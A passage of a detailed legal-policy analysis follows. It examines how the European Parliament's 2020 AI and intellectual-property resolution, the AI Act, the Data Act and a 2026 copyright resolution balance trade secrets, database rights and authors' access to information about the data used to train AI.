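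Modular testing can work when a fault lies in one component, but it suits AI less well when the fault lies in the training data or in how several components interact. An inspector trying to find out why a model rejects too many applicants from one district may need to know who was in the training data, which testing the model from outside can't reliably reveal.

Amendment 26 in the internal market committee would have barred companies from ever using secrecy to stop authorities from examining their algorithms and products. Breyer's amendment 73 in the Legal Affairs Committee called for the competent authorities to have access to code and data. For certain high-risk technologies, such as those that governments use on citizens, it called for public access as well. Amendment 142 would have stated that intellectual property must not undermine supervisory bodies' control of AI decision-making,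 circumvent open-source requirements in public tenders or obstruct connections between digital services.

In paragraph 17, Parliament kept the parts about open source and connections but left out the part about supervisory bodies. It also changed the subject of the sentence from intellectual property regimes to future AI rules. Parliament calls for full transparency of AI decision-making systems in the same paragraph, but did not explain how this fits with the secrecy it defends in paragraph 12. In paragraph 10, it states that intellectual property must always be compatible with other fundamental rights, but does not mention trade secrets in that sentence.

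The omission did less harm to the authorities than it might seem, because the Trade Secrets Directive does not affect laws that require companies to disclose information to authorities in the public interest. In 2020, authorities still lacked a law on AI that gave them access. The AI Act of 2024 provides one for high-risk systems. Under Article 74, supervisory authorities can obtain documentation and training data. They can also demand source code if they need it and other tests and documents prove insufficient. They must keep what they learn confidential. The Act thus largely fulfils amendment 26 and the first half of amendment 73, but it gives the public no comparable right to see code and data.

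### Fair contracts and the Data Act

In paragraph 17, Parliament wants to encourage businesses and sectors to share non-personal data voluntarily under fair contracts, including licences. This suits two companies that each have something the other wants, but it does little for a start-up that needs data from a large manufacturer with nothing to gain by sharing. Séjourné had described that problem when he wrote about lock-in and dominant firms.

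The Data Act, which has applied since 12 September 2025, goes beyond voluntary sharing. It covers connected products, meaning products that collect data about their use or surroundings and can transmit that data, such as wind turbines, cars and factory machines. The "user" is the person or company that owns, rents or leases the product, and the "data holder" is often the manufacturer.

In the wind-farm example, the turbines may send their readings to the manufacturer's service centre. The operator can now demand this data free of charge and tell the manufacturer to pass it to the AI firm. The manufacturer may ask the firm for reasonable compensation, and the firm may not use the data to develop a competing turbine. The manufacturer needs a contract with the operator to use non-personal readings itself, for example to train its own model.

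The operator has gained something close to control over the data without owning it, while the AI firm has gained much less. If the operator refuses to share the readings, as it did at the start, the Data Act gives the firm no claim to them, so the operator's sharing with the firm remains voluntary. But under the act, unfair contract terms on data access and use do not bind the weaker company if the other company imposed them.

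Under Article 43, the database right does not apply to data obtained from or generated by connected products within the act's scope. For such turbine readings, the dispute over whether a sensor obtains or creates data no longer matters, because the right is unavailable either way. This is the revision Parliament had welcomed in paragraph 19, but it is narrow. The right still protects other databases, such as a publisher's collection of court decisions or a job site's advertisements, if their makers invested enough. Companies that train language models are more likely to encounter such databases than turbine data.

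### When trade secrets still justify a refusal

The Data Act protects trade secrets much more than it protects the database right. The manufacturer must first identify which data are trade secrets and agree with the operator on measures to protect them, such as a confidentiality agreement or restricted access. If they cannot agree, or if the operator fails to carry out the measures, the manufacturer may withhold or suspend the data. It may refuse entirely only in exceptional circumstances, when it can show that disclosure is highly likely to cause it serious economic damage despite the measures. Similar rules apply when the data are meant for a third party such as the AI firm.

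The manufacturer must justify a refusal in writing, case by case and with objective evidence, and notify the national authority. The operator can complain to that authority, use a dispute settlement body or go to court. This procedure is more useful than paragraph 18's call for balance because it makes sharing the normal outcome and puts the burden of proof on the company that objects. Its weakness is that it takes time, and a start-up may run out of money while an authority decides whether vibration data reveal the design of a gearbox.

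In November 2025 the Commission published its "digital omnibus", a package of proposed changes to several digital laws, which would widen the grounds for refusal. A data holder could also refuse if it showed a high risk that its trade secrets would reach entities in non-EU countries with weaker protection, or EU companies that such entities control. It would not have to prove serious economic damage as well. Parliament and the national governments in the Council had to approve the change.

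Manufacturers have reason for concern, because a court order against a former business partner does little if nobody will enforce it abroad. But the proposal could let them deny an AI firm data because of the firm's ownership, even if the firm is based in the EU and the operator wants it to have the data. The effect would depend largely on how authorities judge whether another country's protection is weaker, and on how much evidence of a "high risk" they demand from a manufacturer that may prefer to sell its own failure-prediction service.

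## How the resolution weighed AI developers against rights holders

A wind-farm operator that dislikes a developer's terms can withhold its readings, but a novelist has to publish her books to earn a living from them. If a chatbot can describe a minor character from one of her novels, the developer may have trained it on a lawful copy, a pirated copy, or only reviews and a fan's blog. She needs to know which before she can sensibly ask for a fee or go to court, and usually only the developer can tell her.

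### From "highest" to balanced protection

In paragraph 16 of his draft (reproduced by barnoldlaw), Séjourné wanted the Commission to keep aiming for the "highest level of protection of intellectual property for European AI developers" in international negotiations. In paragraph 20 of the adopted text, Parliament instead asked for "balanced and innovation-driven protection" (quoted from the European Parliament's English summary). The new wording comes from Breyer's amendment 140 (reproduced by Parltrack).

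This was probably not a concession to people such as the novelist, although it looks like one. Séjourné's sentence concerned the developers' own rights, such as patents on their inventions and copyright in their code. Breyer's other amendments sought more flexibility in using protected works, so he was very unlikely to be seeking stronger rights for authors. The adopted sentence still names European AI developers as those who should benefit. A developer that builds on other people's material may prefer balanced protection to the highest level, which would presumably protect that material too.

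Paragraph 6 combines two competing demands. Breyer asked for "balanced" protection in amendment 66. Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat who had steered the 2019 Copyright Directive through Parliament, asked for a "high level of protection" in amendment 65, according to Parltrack's *Activities of Axel VOSS related to 2020/2015(INI)*. Parliament adopted both phrases without saying which should take priority if they conflict.

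The end of the same paragraph is more helpful to authors. Parliament holds that encouraging creators to use AI must not harm the interests of human creators. In amendment 68, listed in Parltrack's *7 Amendments of Eva KAILI related to 2020/2015(INI)*, the Greek social democrat Eva Kaili had proposed referring to creators "whose copyright work may be used" in developing and training AI systems. Parliament dropped those words, so the adopted sentence could equally refer to illustrators who lose commissions to image generators.

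In paragraph 9, Parliament calls for the right balance between protecting investments of resources and effort and encouraging creation and sharing. This closely follows amendment 75 by the German social democrat Tiemo Wölken, listed in Parltrack's *17 Amendments of Tiemo WÖLKEN related to 2020/2015(INI)*. It does not settle much between rights holders and AI developers, because a novelist who spent years on a book and a developer who spent millions on a model can both claim to have invested and to be creating something.

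The European Parliament acknowledges the risk to rights holders most clearly in recital D. It says there that AI can make it hard to trace intellectual property rights and apply them to AI output, which can prevent fair payment of the human creators whose original work the technology uses. The recital is almost the same as Kaili's amendment 9, and Séjourné's draft had nothing like it. But a recital only gives reasons, and Parliament does not ask the Commission in any numbered paragraph to make developers pay for training. Paragraph 14 mentions appropriate remuneration only as one of the difficulties that AI-generated creations raise.

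### Permission from the owners of the works used

Séjourné's draft let only the technology's designer stop the publisher of an AI-generated work from owning the rights in it. Paragraph 15 of the adopted text instead gives that veto to the owners of the works used. Only a person or company that lawfully created the AI-generated work could own any rights in it, and only if the owners of any copyrighted material used had consented or a copyright exception applied. Kaili's amendment 102 had likewise required authorisation unless an exception applied. Parliament's English summary omits the exception, which makes the rule look far stricter than it is.

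Suppose a developer trains a chatbot on a novelist's book, and somebody asks the chatbot for a thriller and publishes the result. If the developer used a lawfully accessible copy and the novelist had not opted out, the text and data mining exception would make her consent unnecessary, provided that training counts as mining, as the Advocate General advised in the Like Company case. If she had opted out, or if the copy was pirated, a commercial developer would need her permission. Paragraph 15 therefore mostly repeats the existing rules and changes very little for authors who have never opted out, who are probably the large majority.

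Without the exception, though, the rule would be unworkable. A language model is trained on millions of works, and if all of them count as "used", one missing consent would prevent anyone from owning rights in anything the model helped to write. Parliament did not say whether "used" covers all the training data or only works recognisable in the output. The rule would make more sense under the narrower reading, since a user who asks for a sequel to the novel at least knows whose work is involved.

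Even where the rule applies, it penalises the wrong party. The person who published the thriller loses their rights, although they could not have known what the developer copied, and the developer loses nothing. The publisher may also have no rights to lose, because Parliament observes in the same paragraph that works an AI creates autonomously may not qualify for copyright. The rule would most likely come up when the publisher sued someone for copying the thriller. The copier could then argue in defence that the novelist never consented, and would owe her nothing.

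### A record of the data used

In amendment 119, Kaili addressed the tracing problem by arguing for "a legal requirement to maintain an auditable record of data" throughout the life of an AI system. The requirement would have applied to developers, deployers (those who put a system into use) and users. Parliament kept the reasoning in paragraph 17, which says that registers could help to trace protected works, but dropped the requirement.

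Parliament also left open who would keep a register, how detailed it should be and who could look at it. The novelist could not tell from an entry reading "books, 40 gigabytes" whether her work was used, and even a complete register would not help her if only the developer could read it. Kaili had not fully answered these questions either. The word "auditable" implies that some outsider can check the record, but she gave authors no right to consult it. Extending the duty to users was a mistake, since someone who types questions into a chatbot cannot record what its developer trained it on.

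Recital K refers to transparency about the data used throughout an AI system's life. Kaili had sought specific rules on this for data in general in amendment 46. In the adopted recital, the phrase appears in a clause on personal data, so it helps people whose details a system processes more than it helps authors.

### The summary required by the AI Act

The AI Act turned part of this idea into a legal duty. Under Article 53(1)(d), providers of general-purpose AI models, including open-source ones, must publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content they used for training, using the Commission's template. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply.

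The Commission issued its template on 24 July 2025. Providers must name the large public data sets they used. For material collected from the web, they must list the top 10 per cent of domains by amount of content. Smaller companies may list the top 5 per cent or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. For data licensed from rights holders, providers need only disclose that they have licences and what kind of material these cover, such as text or images. Scannell, Moore and Keaveny (2025), in *AI models must now set out training-data provenance*, describe the outcome as "transparency in aggregate rather than precision in detail".

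The summary describes where material came from but does not identify individual works, so its usefulness to the novelist depends on the source. If it names a public collection of books, she can perhaps search that collection for her title, as many authors did with Books3, a set of pirated books. If it lists a well-known pirate site among the domains, she has good reason to suspect that her book was used. The summary is unlikely to help if the developer bought and scanned printed copies or took her book from a small website.

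In the recitals of the EU's AI Act, lawmakers wrote that the summary of training data should help copyright holders enforce their rights, but should also be broad rather than technically detailed and take due account of trade secrets. These aims conflict, because an author enforcing rights in a particular book usually needs to know whether that book was used.

How much secrecy developers can justify depends on what they would have to reveal. The fact that a model learned from a particular novel has almost no commercial value as a secret, since any competitor can buy the novel. A complete list of the training data, however, could show a competitor which sources the developer chose, which it rejected and in what proportions it mixed fiction, computer code and scientific articles. The developer may have spent a great deal on finding that mixture. Developers that fear lawsuits also benefit from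 secrecy, but this is a poor reason for the law to protect it.

### Parliament's resolution of March 2026

Parliament took a much firmer position on 10 March 2026 in another non-binding resolution, *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence*. It calls for both providers and deployers to be transparent by supplying "an itemised list identifying each item of copyright-protected content used for training", wherever in the world the training took place. This transparency would also cover material that a system looks up while answering a question. The resolution also suggests that the European Union Intellectual Property Office (EUIPO), which registers trade marks and designs, could act as an intermediary and notify rights holders whose content a developer has used.

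The novelist would then no longer have to investigate. She would find her book on the list or hear about it from the EUIPO.

Voss, the rapporteur for the 2026 resolution, had argued in amendment 123 of 2020 that works used to train AI "do not require any new policy consideration" and that the existing copyright framework was "fit for purpose". In paragraph 2 of the resolution, Parliament calls current copyright law "insufficient" for licensing works to generative AI. If Voss agreed with the text he negotiated, his view of the law had changed greatly, but his loyalties seem much the same. In the 2020 amendment, he also opposed new exceptions and wanted licences to govern the use of copyrighted works. He had since seen, with generative AI, how little licensing took place under the old framework.

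Screen Daily reported that the resolution passed by 460 votes to 71, with 88 abstentions, and that European organisations of screen directors and writers welcomed it. It had about 74 per cent support, compared with 89 per cent for Séjourné's resolution, and lost some votes because its demands were more specific.

In recital Y, Parliament answers the trade secret argument in one clause, stating that "mere information" about the third-party content used is not a trade secret under EU law. This seems right for a single title but doubtful for a full list, which could qualify as a secret combination. Parliament cannot settle the point in a resolution, because the courts interpret the Trade Secrets Directive. It is more cautious in paragraph 12, where it wants AI companies to keep detailed records of their crawling, with due regard for trade secrets and a balance between secrecy and effective transparency.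 The two passages are compatible if the names of the works are not secret but companies may keep details of how their crawlers operate confidential.

### A presumption of use

Paragraph 24 contains the resolution's strongest measure. If a provider has not fully met the transparency obligations that Parliament describes, a court would presume that the provider had used protected works. The provider could rebut this presumption with evidence.

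At present, the novelist would generally have to prove that the developer copied her book. She could prompt the chatbot for passages, but short quotations might come from reviews, and a developer can train its chatbot not to reproduce long ones. Under the presumption, she would have to show that the developer's list was missing or incomplete, and the developer would then have to show that her book was not in its data. If she won, the developer would also pay her reasonable legal costs, though EU law already generally requires this of the loser in an intellectual property case.

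The main argument for the presumption is that the developer knows what it copied and the author does not. Without some penalty for not disclosing this, a company is safer from lawsuits if it keeps poor records. LAION, the non-profit that Robert Kneschke sued over his photograph, was easier to sue because it had published its data set for anyone to search. Companies that kept their data sets private were harder to sue, and a presumption would reduce that advantage. Parliament also argues, in paragraph 20, that a licensing market cannot develop without transparency, and it is hard to see how an author could negotiate a price for a use she does not know about.

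Even if a court presumed that the developer had used the novel, the developer could still rely on the mining exception to argue that the use was not infringement. It would normally have to show that its access was lawful, which would be difficult if it had used a pirated copy. If it had bought the book and the novelist had not opted out, she might receive nothing even if she proved the use.

Paragraph 24 is also very broad. Recital AB limits the presumption to "certain conditions" and to "relevant" works, but the request to the Commission does not repeat these limits. Under a literal reading, a provider that left one photograph off its list could be presumed to have used every protected work in existence. A bill that French senators tabled in December 2025 is better on this point because it requires some indication that makes the use of the work plausible. The chatbot's ability to describe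 the minor character might be enough, particularly if no review mentions him.

### Objections to an itemised list

Developers can object that nobody could compile the list. Copyright arises without registration, as Parliament acknowledges in recital G, so a developer that collects a billion web pages has no register to check them against. Most of the pages will contain something protected, including holiday photographs and comments posted under false names. Developers could list the web addresses, but that would not show that an anonymous page contained three chapters of a novel.

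The objection is much weaker for published books, which usually have a title, a named author and an identifying number. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle an American class action brought by authors over books it had downloaded from pirate sites. The settlement included a list of roughly 480,000 works that authors could check for their own. The list covers only certain books, but it shows that a developer's book collection can be itemised.

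Researchers complain instead that a university, which may mine works even if their owners have opted out, would have to document every one of them if it released a generative model for others to use. In paragraph 4, Parliament asks the Commission to ensure that research is not restricted, but neither the demand for a list nor the presumption exempts research. The burden would be far heavier for a research group with two engineers or a European start-up than for a large company. The effect on start-ups is in tension with Parliament's worry in recital AH about dependence on a few large non-European firms.

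Disclosure appeals to groups that promote open access to knowledge because it lets outsiders study what a model learned from. But these groups worry that a developer wary of the consequences of an error might leave out old books whose owners nobody can find, or freely licensed material with unclear paperwork, and buy large catalogues from major publishers instead. That would reduce the variety of the training data and mainly benefit rights holders who already have lawyers and sales departments.

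A right to ask would meet many of these objections. The novelist would submit her title and perhaps a sample of the text, and the developer or the EUIPO would tell her whether the book was in the data, without giving competitors the whole list. The developer would still need records detailed enough to answer, which is close to what Kaili proposed in 2020. Because Article 4 lets developers keep their copies only as long as mining requires, they would need to keep an index or digital fingerprints of the works after deleting the texts, and fingerprints can miss translations and heavily edited extracts. A right to ask is still a better starting point than a universal list, with the presumption reserved for developers that cannot or will not answer.

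### The Commission's replies

The Commission's 2010 agreement with Parliament required it to tell Parliament in writing, within three months, how it had responded to a resolution's requests. Parltrack's list of documents for the 2020 file does not include such a reply. The Commission adopted an action plan on intellectual property in November 2020, a month after the vote, and the timing suggests that it had largely prepared the plan before then. AI4Media's *Intellectual property rights in AI initiatives* lists balanced protection among the objectives that the plan shares with the resolution.

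The European Commission welcomed the 2026 resolution in its *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026). The resolution does not oblige the Commission to propose an itemised list or a presumption of use. Séjourné is a member of this Commission, but another executive vice-president, Henna Virkkunen, is responsible for copyright policy.
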